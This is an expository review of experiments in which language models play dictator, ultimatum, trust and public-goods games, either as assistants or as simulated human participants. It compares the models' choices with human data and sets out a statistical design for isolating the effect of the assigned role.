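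DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Polachek and colleagues printed two examples. In one, the model goes back and forth between offering 1 rupee out of 20, based on its reading of the instructions, and offering 5, 8 or 10, based on its guess at what a human might offer, before settling on 5. It weighs two interpretations of the researcher's request and doesn't consider any interest of its own in the money.

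### Models released in 2026

None of these four studies includes a model from 2026, and newer models have replaced nearly all the ones in the tables. Results differ so much between neighbouring versions, such as Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, that the older averages are a poor guide to current models.

The closest results for current models come from a different game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) put models in a collective-risk game, in which players pay into a common fund over ten rounds and may lose what they have left if the group misses a target. When every partner paid a fair share of 2 units per round, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did the same in all 50 games and GPT-5.6 Luna in 46 of 50. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, paid exactly 2 every round in only 22 games, though it nearly always helped reach the target. The older Qwen3-235B paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in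 the last, which left the group one payment short in 47 games.

The two 2026 models therefore stick closely to equal shares, as their predecessors did in dictator games. But players in this game have a reason to pay, since everyone may lose if the group misses the target, so the result is weak evidence of whether the models would give money to a stranger and get nothing in return.

Recent studies of the dictator game also tend not to call the model an assistant. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the system prompt "Standard allocation experiment." and lets the model transfer money to "another anonymous participant", which makes the model a participant too. Zhang and colleagues used the label "decision maker".

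### Does giving cost the assistant anything?

An assistant has no use for money, so giving it away seems to show nothing about generosity. Einwiller and colleagues list the lack of self-interest as one possible explanation for the even splits. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its own experiments, where the models received instructions about a $30 lottery that only the original human players could win.

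The objection is a serious one for comparisons between models and people. Fehr and Schmidt's formula counts each dollar the player keeps as worth exactly 1, so the guilt and envy weights measure dislike of inequality relative to interest in money. A chooser that disliked inequality as much as the average person but valued its own dollars only a quarter as much would have fitted weights four times the human ones, or about 1.7 and 2.0. Mistral Small 3.1's are 1.5 and 2.1. The high weights that Cook and colleagues found could therefore reflect a strong dislike of inequality or a weak interest in money, and the formula can't distinguish the two.

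However, having no use for money doesn't explain why models split it in half. A chooser who doesn't care about money might as well keep it all, as Gemma 3 did in Cook and colleagues' game. If it cared only about the other player, it would give everything away. Someone would choose an even split if both players had an equal claim to the money, and models probably choose it because it is the standard fair answer in the text and feedback they learned from. The choice then shows something about the assistant character, even though the assistant gives up nothing by making it.

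Cook and colleagues say that language models "don't actually want anything" and use preference to mean a regular pattern in choices, which a developer would need to know about before letting a model handle money. A preference in this sense doesn't require that giving hurts, but it matters whether the pattern holds when the money belongs to someone else. The advice prompts of Araujo and Uhlig give some evidence on this. Llama 3.3's offers were about 72 points lower when it advised a user than when it played for itself. The DeepSeek model's were 13 points lower, GPT-5 mini's 10 and Llama 3.2's 5, while Gemma 3 and Mistral 7B hardly changed. So at least some models offer more when the imaginary money is their own than when it is a user's, as the objection would predict.

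Researchers have also tried to give models a stake in their choices, or at least told them they have one. *Artificial Effort* (2026) compares prompts that promise payment for each correct answer with prompts that don't, and separately varies whether the model is asked to simulate human behaviour. Nobody pays the model in any of these conditions. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), the model chooses between a gamble and a sure amount of tokens. The prompt states that the final number of tokens determines how many extra GPU cores the recipient will get, or how strongly the recipient's future responses will be steered towards helpful and aligned behaviour.

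These are better candidates than dollars, since an AI system could in principle use more computing power. A dictator game with GPU cores in place of money would test the objection. If a model that splits $100 evenly kept most of the cores, its even split of the money would suggest indifference to money. If it split the cores evenly as well, that explanation would be less plausible, unless the model had treated the cores as imaginary too. A model told that its answer has consequences may not take the claim seriously, and one that has learned to recognise experiments may give the same fair-sounding answer whatever the prize.

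## How does a model play when told to be a human participant?

A model told to play a person with a clear motive usually acts on that motive, so it keeps the money when playing a selfish person and splits it when playing a kind one. When the prompt instead describes the person by age, job and personality type, models mostly give away either nothing or half. Changing those details moves the models' choices in the same direction as human choices only some of the time.

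### Simulated subjects with assigned preferences

In a 2023 paper, John Horton, an economist at MIT, proposed that economists use language models as simulated subjects. Economists have long imagined a person, *Homo economicus*, with given money, information and preferences, and deduced what this person would do. Horton suggested describing the same things to a language model and observing its choices. He called the simulated person *Homo silicus*. Horton and colleagues, who rewrote the paper in 2026 with newer models, give two reasons this might work. Developers design models to respond much as a person would, and the training text includes people discussing what to buy and how to bargain, along with most published social science.

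Horton tested sharing with Charness and Rabin's dictator games, in which the dictator picks one of two fixed allocations. In one game, the dictator can take 600 and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave the other player 700. A selfish dictator picks the first. A dictator who cares only about the total picks the second, as does one who cares only about equality, since the gap is 200 instead of 300. Horton added a sentence before the rules saying whether the player cared about their own payoff, the total or equality. The models were versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from before ChatGPT. Phelps and Russell (2024) report in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* that only the newer versions followed the sentence, which made no difference to the older ones.

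The 2026 rewrite repeats the test with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model, each playing every game 100 times. All four followed their assigned motive almost perfectly. The main exception was a game where the more equal option is spiteful. DeepSeek and Llama did not choose that option even when told to care only about fairness, and arguably a fair-minded person wouldn't either.

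Without the sentence about motives, Llama leaned towards the selfish option and the other three models towards the larger total. Each model was fairly consistent from one run to the next, whereas the human players disagreed with one another. In one game, 52% of people chose 400 for each player and the rest chose an unequal option with a larger total. Charness and Rabin's results were almost certainly in the models' training data, but the models still didn't reproduce them.

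This result is hard to reconcile with another claim in the same paper. Horton and colleagues argue that a model works more like a random number generator than an average of its training data, so a model trained on many different people would give many different answers. If that held for these games, 100 runs with no assigned motive should vary roughly as much as 100 people would, but they varied much less, more like one person answering 100 times.

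Assigned traits can also make a model's answers more uniform than people's. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4 one of six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and asked how fair it was for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Right-leaning characters were more tolerant of the increase, as one would expect. But in about half of the 24 combinations of outlook and price, all 100 answers were identical, which seems unlikely among 100 real people with the same outlook.

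### Assigned characters and described people

Phelps and Russell extended the method from motives to characters, writing three descriptions for each of four types. One selfish character was a shrewd businessperson who exploits chances for profit, and one altruistic character was a selfless philanthropist. A control group had no character. The researchers tested three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. They also randomly varied incidental features of the prompt, such as capital letters and the order of the options, so that the result would not depend on a single wording.

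The dictator could give one of five amounts, and nearly all the answers were either nothing or half. The table shows the average share given and how often each type cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, the players earn $5 each if both cooperate and $3 each if both refuse. If only one cooperates, that player earns nothing and the other earns $7.

| Character | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in the repeated game |
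|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |

The order is sensible, but the selfish and competitive characters were much less extreme in the repeated game than in the dictator game, and still cooperated about a third of the time or more. The description almost determines the answer in the dictator game, while in the repeated game a selfish player can have reasons to cooperate for a while and a kind one can have reasons to stop.

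Even so, the altruists typically gave only half, and the difference between them and the cooperative characters was too small to be statistically reliable. By comparison, about 5% of ordinary people in Engel's data give away everything without being told to be selfless. One likely reason is that the rules for every player, altruists included, stated that the object was to earn money for themselves. That instruction probably also helps explain why the control group gave only 18%, compared with a human average of about 28%.

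The control group used three openings, "You are a participant in a psychology experiment", "You are a helpful assistant" and a blank that named no role. Separate results for each opening would be very useful, but the published average combines all three.

The design implies 1,620 dictator games per group. The control group, in which the model had no character to play, produced 1,469 usable answers, so about 9% were missing because the model refused to play or gave an invalid choice. In the groups with a character, 2% or fewer were missing. Giving the model a character, such as a businessperson, seems to make it more likely to play for imaginary money.

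Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, gave models identities closer to those of real participants than a motive or a stereotype. They had GPT-4 write 53 characters, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background, and then had models play trust games as these characters. The sender could send up to $10, which was tripled as usual. In a second game the receiver couldn't return anything, so the only reason to send money was generosity.

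People sent $6.00 on average when money could come back and $3.60 when it couldn't. GPT-4's characters sent $6.90 and $6.30. The possibility of a return therefore raised the average by $2.40 for people and $0.60 for the model, a quarter as much. Xie and colleagues count this as agreement because GPT-4 also sent more when it could expect something in return. When no return was possible, the typical character kept $3.70 and sent $6.30, which was tripled to give the other player $18.90.

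In another pair of games, the player could keep a sure sum or take a risk with a 46% chance of paying off. When the risk was a gamble, 29% of people took it, and when it depended on another person's trustworthiness, 54% did. For GPT-4's characters the figures were 21% and 72%, so here the model doubled the human difference instead of shrinking it. The case for using GPT-4 as a stand-in for people is that it got the direction of the effects right, though it made some too large and others too small. Smaller models such as Llama 2 13B often got the direction wrong as well.

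The variety among the characters came from GPT-4, which invented them and then played them. One, whom it played as believing strongly in the goodness of humanity, sent all $10. Another, an analyst who noted knowing nothing about the other player, sent $5. The results therefore show how GPT-4 imagines a varied group, which may differ a good deal from a group that a laboratory recruits.

### Random people in the dictator game

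Ma's is the most thorough study of models told to play described people in the dictator game. Ma drew each character's details at random instead of inventing them. The nine demographic features were age (between 20 and 60), gender, education, marital status, race, Hispanic background, household income, occupation and industry, with options taken from two large US surveys. Each character also had one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, a popular scheme that classes people as introverted or extraverted, thinking or feeling, and so on. The model's temperature was also set at random, between 0 and 1.

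The other player was a friend, a stranger whom the character would meet afterwards, or a stranger whom the character would never meet. In some games the dictator could only give money, and in others could also take it. Ma had ten 2024 models play 10,000 of these games each. The models were GPT-4o and nine open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3 families. Ma also ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B as an extra check.

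In the design Ma calls "Sense of Self", a human-participant prompt told the model to be a person and decide how much to transfer. In the other, called "Theory of Mind" after the psychologists' term for understanding other people's minds, a prediction prompt gave the model a person's profile and had it predict what that person would do. The second design can show whether a model that imitates people badly can still predict their choices.

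#### Nothing or half

For most models, transfers clustered at nothing and half. They varied much less than one would expect from thousands of people with different jobs, incomes and temperaments. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to a continuous range.

Ma contrasts this with Engel's figures and concludes that models lack the continuous spread of human choices. The contrast is weaker than it looks, partly because human choices cluster too. About 58% of Engel's dictators gave nothing, half or everything, so the models mainly lack choices like those of the other 42%, who gave something in between.

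Ma's games also differ from Engel's typical game, in which the recipient starts with nothing. In Ma's games both players start with the same amount, and only the dictator receives an extra sum to divide. If each player has $50 and the dictator gets another $20, a dictator who gives nothing ends up with $70 and the other player with $50. In an ordinary $20 dictator game, the same choice leaves them with $20 and $0. People would probably keep everything more often when the other player already has money, because doing so is less harsh. The option to take money should lower gifts further, as it does in experiments with people. A model that kept everything more often than Engel's dictators did might therefore be imitating people well in these games. Testing this would require recruiting people to play them, which Ma didn't do.

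A third difficulty is that Ma analysed only the games in which the model worked out both players' final amounts correctly. This kept 96% of the games for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The final amounts are easier to work out when the model gives nothing than when it gives $17 out of $43. If small models made more mistakes with awkward amounts, the filter removed the in-between choices that seemed to be missing. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since GPT-4o passed the check in 96% of its games.

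#### Do the details push in the human direction?

The study mainly tests what influences the models' choices. For each model, Ma fitted a regression, which estimates how much the share given changes with each feature when the others are held constant. A feature counted as a match if its effect was statistically significant and in the direction that earlier human studies report. For instance, people give more to friends than to strangers, and feeling types should give more than thinking types.

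GPT-4o matched the human direction on two of the 14 features and Llama 3.1 405B on ten. The highest possible score was 12, because human studies have inconsistent results on the effect of household income, and temperature is a software setting that people don't have. The table uses 12 as the total and sorts the matches into three groups of four features.

| Model | Valid games (of 10,000) | Demographic features | Personality features | Features of the situation | Total (of 12) |
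|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,997 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | – | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,442 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4,582 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,020 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 8,271 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9,633 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Phi-3 14B | 2,980 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 9,561 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 535 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
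| Phi-3 3.8B | 773 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two lowest-scoring models had very few valid games, which makes any effect harder to detect, so their scores are not very informative. GPT-4o had more than 9,500 valid games, and it still gave about the same amount whether its character was male or female, married or single, introverted or extraverted. It gave more to a stranger it would meet later, and less when it had the option to take.

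Ma suggests that developers' efforts to remove bias may have caused this. A company that sells an assistant has good reason to train it not to treat people differently because of their sex or marital status, and the same training would make the model bad at portraying how men and women differ in the laboratory. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the experiment because OpenAI doesn't publish what it did to GPT-4o.

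Across all 11 models, the features of the situation matched in 30 of 44 cases, personality in 24 and demographics in 14. No model matched on age. Part of the reason may be that demographic differences in human giving are smaller and less certain than the difference between giving to a friend and giving to a stranger. One problem with the personality features is that studies of human generosity commonly use the Big Five traits, while Ma used Myers-Briggs. Ma chose it mainly because it is practical for computational work, and notes that the two schemes are strongly related.

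The scoring also ignores the size of an effect. A model that gave friends half and strangers nothing would score the same as one that gave friends slightly more than strangers. The ten matches therefore show that Llama 3.1 405B has learned whether many of these features raise or lower giving, but not that it gives the amounts such people give.

The prediction design did little better. Llama 3.1 405B matched on ten features again, Llama 3.1 70B rose from seven to ten, and GPT-4o rose from two to four. If GPT-4o's results were flat only because training as a polite assistant kept it from playing a stingy person, it should have recovered when it only had to predict what a stingy person would do. It recovered only slightly, so part of the problem seems to be that it doesn't accurately represent how giving varies between people.

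Ma also had each model explain its choices, and counted words in the explanations that psychologists associate with compassion and empathy, such as "love", "friends" or "should". People who use more of these words should give larger gifts. The models matched that pattern in 31 of 80 tests for compassion and 21 of 100 for empathy. I wouldn't rely much on this result, because the empathy list includes words as common as "I" and "is", and Ma warns that a model may give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

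### Levels of a dark trait

Personality types mention generosity only indirectly, so *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) used a trait that is directly about taking advantage of others. Psychologists call it the Dark Factor of Personality, the tendency to pursue one's own interest at other people's expense that narcissism, psychopathy and similar traits share. The researchers described characters at five levels of the trait, from one who rarely harms others and puts fairness ahead of personal gain to one who is ruthless and willing to manipulate people. They gave these descriptions to 17 open models, all small enough to run locally, and had them play an ultimatum game. They then compared the models' play with that of 4,166 people who had played the same game and taken a questionnaire on the trait.

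The game had only two possible offers out of €40: an even split, or €32 for the proposer and €8 for the responder. The models offered the even split 91% of the time at the lowest level of the trait and 17% at the highest. People with higher scores also made fewer fair offers, but the decline was gentler. Each step up in the trait roughly halved people's odds of making a fair offer (the number of fair offers for every unfair one), while it cut the models' odds to a little under 40% of their previous value. If people at the lowest level also made fair offers 91% of the time, the human rate of decline would leave about 41% at the highest level, compared with 17% for the models. The comparison is rough, since a level in a prompt may not equal a point on a questionnaire.

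As responders, the models had to accept or reject the €8. They accepted about 80% of the time at every level of the trait, though their written reasons mentioned fairness more at some levels than at others. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models adopted the trait in their wording but not in their motives. The steady acceptance rate may not show this. A ruthless character would take €8 over nothing, and a gentle one would have no wish to punish anybody, so both might accept. The comparison with humans doesn't settle the question, because Ferraz and colleagues say in some places that people high in the trait accept unfair offers more often, and in another that they reject them more often. The odds ratio they quote, 0.40 for acceptance, fits the claim that such people reject more often.

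They also report that models made fair offers 49% of the time and humans 81%, and take this as a sign that models are more selfish by default. But the 49% averages five levels with equal weight, so a fifth of the simulated proposers were at the most ruthless level. Nobody has shown that a fifth of the public is like that. The experimenters chose this mix of levels, and a different mix would give a different average.

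### Following a trait and playing an ordinary person

The 49% figure mixes two abilities that researchers often treat as one. One is acting out a description, as when the prompt says that the player is selfish and the model gives nothing. The other is standing in for a person the prompt doesn't describe. Economists who run a dictator game don't tell participants how generous to be, because the experiment is meant to measure how generous they already are.

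When a model told to play a selfish character keeps all $10, this shows that it understands the word "selfish" and can work out what a selfish person would do with the money. The old GPT-3 models couldn't do this. But the researcher told the model to be selfish, so the result can't show how common selfishness is or how much someone with mixed feelings would give.

Across these studies, models tended to follow a description more reliably the more directly it bore on the choice. "You only care about your own payoff" is nearly an instruction to pick one option, and models followed it almost every time. Describing a model as having the dark trait or being a businessperson also changed its choices strongly. Myers-Briggs types affected some models, while age and marital status had almost no effect. Horton and colleagues describe similar findings by Manning and Horton, in which giving simulated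 players a hobby or a favourite television programme did little to make them resemble people more closely, but giving them a motive helped.

The details usually available about laboratory participants are the sort that work worst for simulating them. A 43-year-old married warehouse worker could give nothing or half, and age and job barely help to predict which. To simulate that person, a model has to add something the prompt leaves out. To simulate a hundred such people, it has to vary what it adds, in about the right proportions. The evidence suggests that models tend to add the same thing each time.

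Newer models don't clearly do better at imitating people when the prompt gives them no character to play. Polachek and colleagues told models to respond as a human without describing one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest they tested, still gave the same answer every time at most of the stakes. One person might well play that way, but answers from a group of people would vary. Horton and colleagues get closer to a human group by mixing selfish, fair-minded and efficiency-minded characters, but they fit the proportions to human data, so the model doesn't supply them.

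## What happens when the same model gets both prompts?

No published study seems to have run the simplest version of this comparison on any model, including those released in 2026. In that version, one model would play the same game twice, and only the word for the chooser would change, from "human" to "AI". Similar studies suggest that giving a model a new role often changes its choices, though how often depends on the game. They also suggest that a model given a description of a person to play doesn't reliably choose more like real people than the plain assistant does.

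### Studies that come close

Most studies that give a model a human role have no AI role to compare it with. Ma's two designs, for example, had the model either play a person or predict one. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had four open models, including Google's Gemma 4, play a repeated game as 20 invented Portuguese characters. In each round, both players earn 3 points if they both split and 1 point if they both steal. If only one steals, that player earns 5 points and the other earns nothing. Both players split in about 74% of 2,400 rounds. No model played without a character, so it is unclear how much of this cooperation came from the characters.

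*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) describes a game between four players called Industrialist, Government, Activist and Citizen, and compares play with and without a short description of who each player is and what it wants. The researchers kept the payoffs and options the same and varied the wording, which is good practice. But the players without a description still had their titles, so neither condition addressed the model as an AI assistant.

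Two other studies contain part of the comparison. Polachek and colleagues told the model to respond as a human in every prompt. Phelps and Russell pooled the participant and assistant openings in their control group, but their raw data could show how the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 responded to each opening.

*Is AI Becoming More Human?* varied whom the model acted for in the ultimatum game. When the models played the responder on behalf of a human, all five raised the lowest share they would accept, by 11 to 26 percentage points. The responder is an AI in both cases, so this shows the effect of having a human client, not of being human.

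### An assistant with human traits

The most detailed evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who added human traits to an assistant prompt. They tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) on five decisions: how much to give in a dictator game, how much to offer in an ultimatum game, the lowest ultimatum offer to accept, how much to contribute to a public good, and how many of 100 boxes to open in a gamble. Each opened box earns the player a dollar, but the player loses everything if an opened box contains a bomb.

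As the plain assistant, GPT-4o gave $50 of its $100 in all 100 dictator games. But as the responder in the ultimatum game, it was willing to accept $1 in all 100 answers, well below what people demanded on average. A person who gave half because they disliked unequal splits would probably object to getting $1 while the other player kept $99.

Among the other assistants, DeepSeek and Qwen also gave more than people did in the dictator game, but DeepSeek contributed more than people to the public good and Qwen contributed less. Llama's gifts didn't differ reliably from the human average.

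Wang and colleagues then tried 14 personas. Eight added a gender, age, education level or ethnicity to the assistant. The other six replaced the assistant with an occupation, such as "You are a mathematician", followed by a list of the job's tasks. The table shows how often each change to the prompt significantly altered a model's average answer. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and the study's design.

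| What changed | Comparisons | Significant changes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any persona | 280 | 100 | 35.7% |
| Occupation | 120 | 58 | 48.3% |
| Gender, age, education or ethnicity | 160 | 42 | 26.3% |
| Any persona, ultimatum responder only | 56 | 29 | 51.8% |
| Any persona, public goods only | 56 | 7 | 12.5% |
| Menu of 21 amounts instead of a free choice | 20 | 11 | 55.0% |

Occupations changed answers almost twice as often as the other traits. Their prompts were the only persona prompts without the word "assistant", so part of the difference could come from the model leaving its default role. But they were also much longer, and their lists of tasks could have affected the choices on their own. A prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant who works as a mathematician", with the same list, would have separated the two explanations.

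The difference between 55.0% for the menu and 35.7% for the personas is not quite statistically significant, but Cook and colleagues also found that personas had a fairly weak influence. In their experiments, disguising the game changed the model's choices more reliably than giving it a persona.

A statistically significant change can be tiny when a model's answers hardly vary. Suppose a persona led GPT-4o to give $45 instead of $50 in 10 answers out of 100. Its average would fall by only 50 cents, but the test would detect the change because the original answers were all the same. Llama's answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22% of the available range across the five decisions. If its dictator gifts varied that much, the average would have to move by at least $6 for the test to detect the change. The 35.7% could therefore include some trivial changes and miss some large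 ones.

Wang and colleagues also ran what they call a Turing test. They repeatedly drew one answer from the model and one from a human player, and compared how common each answer was among people. A model passed if its answer was at least as common as the player's in more than half of the draws. GPT-4o passed in all the games, even though it gave away the same amount every time in the dictator game.

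That is possible because the test rewards typical answers and ignores variety. Wang and colleagues used different human data, but Engel's figures, in which about 36% of dictators gave nothing, illustrate how a model could pass without resembling a group of people. A model that always gave half would lose only when the person drawn gave nothing, so it would pass with 64%. A model that always kept everything would never lose.

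### What consistent choices can show

Wang and colleagues also gave the models a set of budget tasks, and none of the 112 comparisons showed a significant effect of persona. These results don't show whether playing a human or an assistant matters for such tasks, because the comparisons didn't include an assistant. The baseline prompt used "human decision maker", and the personas changed this to "a male decision maker" or "a mathematician".

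The researchers measured the critical cost efficiency index, which is also unsuited to showing a change of role. The economist Sydney Afriat devised it to measure how consistent a set of choices is with one stable set of preferences. An index of 1 means that the choices never contradict each other.

Suppose a player divides 100 points with a stranger. In round A, each point is worth $1 to the player or 50 cents to the stranger. The player keeps 20 points ($20) and gives the stranger 80 ($40). In round B the rates are reversed, and the player keeps 80 points ($40) and gives the stranger 20 ($20).

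These choices contradict each other because the player chose each outcome over the other when both were available. In round A, the player could have had round B's outcome for 80 points (40 kept and 40 given), with 20 left over. In round B, the player could likewise have had round A's outcome for 80 points. The index measures how much the budgets would have to shrink before the contradiction disappeared. With 80 points instead of 100, the player would have nothing left over after choosing the other round's outcome, so the index is 0.8.

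The four models' consistency scores averaged between 0.953 and 1.000 over 25 rounds, compared with 0.86 to 0.98 for people in comparable experiments, so the models were at least as consistent as most human groups. But in one of the two tasks, where the player invested points in two risky assets, the prompt told the model to "maximize your payoff". Putting every point into the asset with the higher return earns the most on average and scores a perfect 1. GPT-4o and DeepSeek both scored 1.000 on this task, so a persona could not raise their scores.

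More importantly, very different preferences can be equally consistent. A player who keeps every point in all 25 rounds scores 1, as does one who gives every point away or always equalises the payoffs. A one-line program could also score 1 by following one of these rules. If a model kept everything as a human participant and split evenly as an assistant, it would score 1 in both roles, so comparing the scores would show no effect of the role. A high score shows that the choices follow a stable rule, but not what the rule is or whether it reflects the assistant, an imagined person or economics texts in the training data.

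### An assistant beside members of six societies

The study of "synthetic cultural agents" by González Bonorino and colleagues compares the assistant, simulated humans and real humans. GPT-3.5 played either as a member of one of the six societies or as an assistant without a profile. The researchers report comparable results with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They conclude that the simulated members resemble the real ones "qualitatively" where data exist, but their published counts give limited support for this.

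In the ultimatum game, the model answered yes or no to each possible offer 100 times. The table compares the offer the model approved most often with the most common real offer. It also shows how often real responders rejected offers of any size, and how often the model rejected low offers of 10% to 30%.

| Chooser | Most common real offer | Offer the model approved most often | Real rejections, all offers | Model's rejections of low offers |
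|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 50% | 60% | 0% | 73% |
| Orma | 30% | 60% | 4% | 72% |
| Tsimané | 25% | 60% and 70% | 0% | 68% |
| Hadza | 30% | 60% | 24% | 77% |
| Machiguenga | 15% | 60% | 4.8% | 54% |
| Yanomami | no data | 50% and 60% | no data | 91% |
| Assistant without a profile | – | 60% | – | nearly all |

The profiles hardly changed the model's most common offer, which was 60% for the assistant and most of the simulated members, while the most common real offers ranged from 15% to 50%. Rejections did differ between the simulated societies. As in the field data, the simulated Hadza rejected low offers more often than the simulated Tsimané and Machiguenga did. But the simulated Aché rejected them almost as often as the simulated Hadza, whereas the real Aché rejected no offers.

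Some rejections are hard to explain as human behaviour. The simulated Yanomami turned down an offer of the entire $10 in 62 of 100 cases. A simulated Hadza member refused $6 on the grounds that taking more than the proposer would violate the tribe's egalitarian values. That refusal seems more like a caricature of an egalitarian society, drawn from a written profile, than like a person's response to being offered most of a day's wage.

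The dictator game results are even stranger. Across the six societies and 11 possible gifts, the simulated members approved only 178 of 6,600 proposals, or about 3%. They agreed to keep everything in 63 of 600 cases and to split evenly in 13 of 600. A real dictator has to choose some division, so someone who refuses both to keep the money and to share it hasn't expressed a preference. The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. Members were asked whether they accepted a proposal to give "at most" a certain amount, which is an odd way to ask how much someone would like to give.

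These refusals undermine the comparison with the field data. The real Tsimané and Orma most commonly gave half, but the simulated ones approved keeping everything more often than any other split. The Hadza are the exception, because both the real and simulated Hadza favoured giving little or nothing. González Bonorino and colleagues describe the simulated Yanomami as the closest to purely selfish players, because they approved only four of 1,100 proposals. But a selfish dictator would have approved the proposal to give nothing every time, and the simulated Yanomami approved it only once.

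The assistant rejected the proposal to give nothing all 100 times, which the researchers interpret as generosity. But the simulated Aché and Yanomami rejected it almost as often, 97 and 99 times respectively.

### How to run a clean test

A study that isolated the role would need four openings that differ as little as possible.

| Purpose | Opening |
|---|---|
| Human role | "You are a human decision maker." |
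| AI role | "You are an AI decision maker." |
| Unnamed role | "You are a decision maker." |
| Check on trivial changes | "You are the decision maker." |

The last opening changes only "a" to "the", which shouldn't affect a choice about money. If it shifts the giving rate by three points, a three-point gap between the human and AI roles is weak evidence that the role matters. The test could also include "You are a helpful assistant", so that researchers can compare the results with earlier studies.

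Each opening would come before the same decisions, such as the dictator's gift, both ultimatum roles, both trust game roles and the public goods contribution. Testing only one game would be risky, because personas changed 52% of the ultimatum responders' answers in Wang and colleagues' study but only 13% of the public goods contributions. The answer format, the temperature and any worked example should be the same for both openings. An example in which the player gives $40 may pull answers towards $40.

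#### Keep the other player the same

All four prompts should describe the recipient in the same words, such as "an anonymous person whom you will never meet". In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, models offered between 4 and 25 percentage points more when the responder was human, so a change of recipient alone could look like an effect of the role.

The effect also appears outside the ultimatum game. In *Social Priors* (2026), a specially trained version of the open model OLMo played a trust game. It sent an average of $3.50 to a device and $1.50 to a person, although both had the same record of exploiting their partners. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models' contributions to a repeated public goods game changed measurably when researchers told them, sometimes falsely, that they were playing against themselves.

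Leon and colleagues kept the other player's prompt fixed, but that player, GPT-4.1 mini, responded to what each character wrote, so its behaviour could differ between characters. The dictator game avoids this problem because the recipient says nothing and makes no choices, so it is the cleanest starting point.

#### Why 100 repeats aren't 100 observations

The researchers should write at least ten versions of the rules for each game and use the same versions with every opening, because repeating one prompt shows how a model responds to that wording rather than to the role.

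Suppose that a model's average giving rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and that answers to any single wording vary with a standard deviation of 4 (invented numbers). With k wordings and n answers to each, the typical error in the estimated average is

√(8²/k + 4²/(k × n))

More repeats shrink only the second term. The table compares this error with the one a researcher would get by treating every answer as independent.

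| Design | Answers | Error if every answer counts as independent | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 repeats | 100 | 0.4 points | 8.0 points |
| 1 wording, 10,000 repeats | 10,000 | 0.04 points | 8.0 points |
| 10 wordings, 10 repeats each | 100 | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 wordings, 1 answer each | 100 | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

Here, 100 answers to one wording give about as much information as 1.25 independent answers, and ten answers to each of ten wordings give about as much as 12. In the extreme case, GPT-4o gave exactly $50 all 100 times. The calculated error is therefore zero, but the gifts all came from a single wording, so they can't show what the model would do with another.

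*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes two ways to interpret a model's repeated answers. They could be the choices of one individual who varies a little from day to day, or each answer could be a random draw from the whole human population. Under the first interpretation, it would be a mistake to calculate statistics as if 100 answers came from 100 people.

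Phelps and Russell avoided part of this problem. They counted each combination of a character description and a set of incidental prompt features as one "participant". Each group had three descriptions with 30 combinations each, so 90 participants, although it was due to play 1,620 dictator games. In a test of roles, the equivalent is to average the results for each wording and compare those averages.

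Using the same wordings in every role also makes the comparison more precise, because a wording that encourages giving will usually do so in both the human and AI roles, and its effect cancels out. If the gap between the two roles still varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 6 points, ten wordings with ten answers each give a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points for the average gap. Twenty wordings reduce it to about 2.9 points. Four openings, six decisions, ten wordings and ten repeats require 2,400 answers per model, about a quarter of what Ma collected from each.

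#### Check the role and count the refusals

A model can ignore a role or forget it halfway through its reasoning. To check, the researcher can ask in the same conversation whether the model answered as a person or as an AI, waiting until after each choice so that the question doesn't influence it. The model might just repeat the word from the prompt, so a less direct question also helps, such as what it would do with the money it kept. A model playing a person might mention rent, while one answering as an AI assistant would probably point out that it can't spend money. The same questions would show which role the model adopts when the prompt doesn't name one.

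The main comparison should still include answers that fail this check. If the researcher dropped every "human" answer in which the model spoke as an AI, the remaining answers could come mostly from wordings that already suggested a person, and the two roles would no longer share the same wordings.

Researchers should also count refusals as results and, as Wang and colleagues recommend, report the share of invalid answers. In their budget tasks, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen never gave an invalid answer under the "human decision maker" prompt, but an AI role may well produce more refusals.

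The researcher can also calculate how much the refusals could change the average. Suppose 20 out of 100 AI-role answers are refusals and the other 80 give $50 on average. The true average is $40 if the 20 would all have given nothing, and $60 if they would each have given the full $100. If the human role averaged $45, the researcher couldn't tell which role gives more. With only two refusals, the true average would be between $49 and $51, and $45 would clearly be lower.

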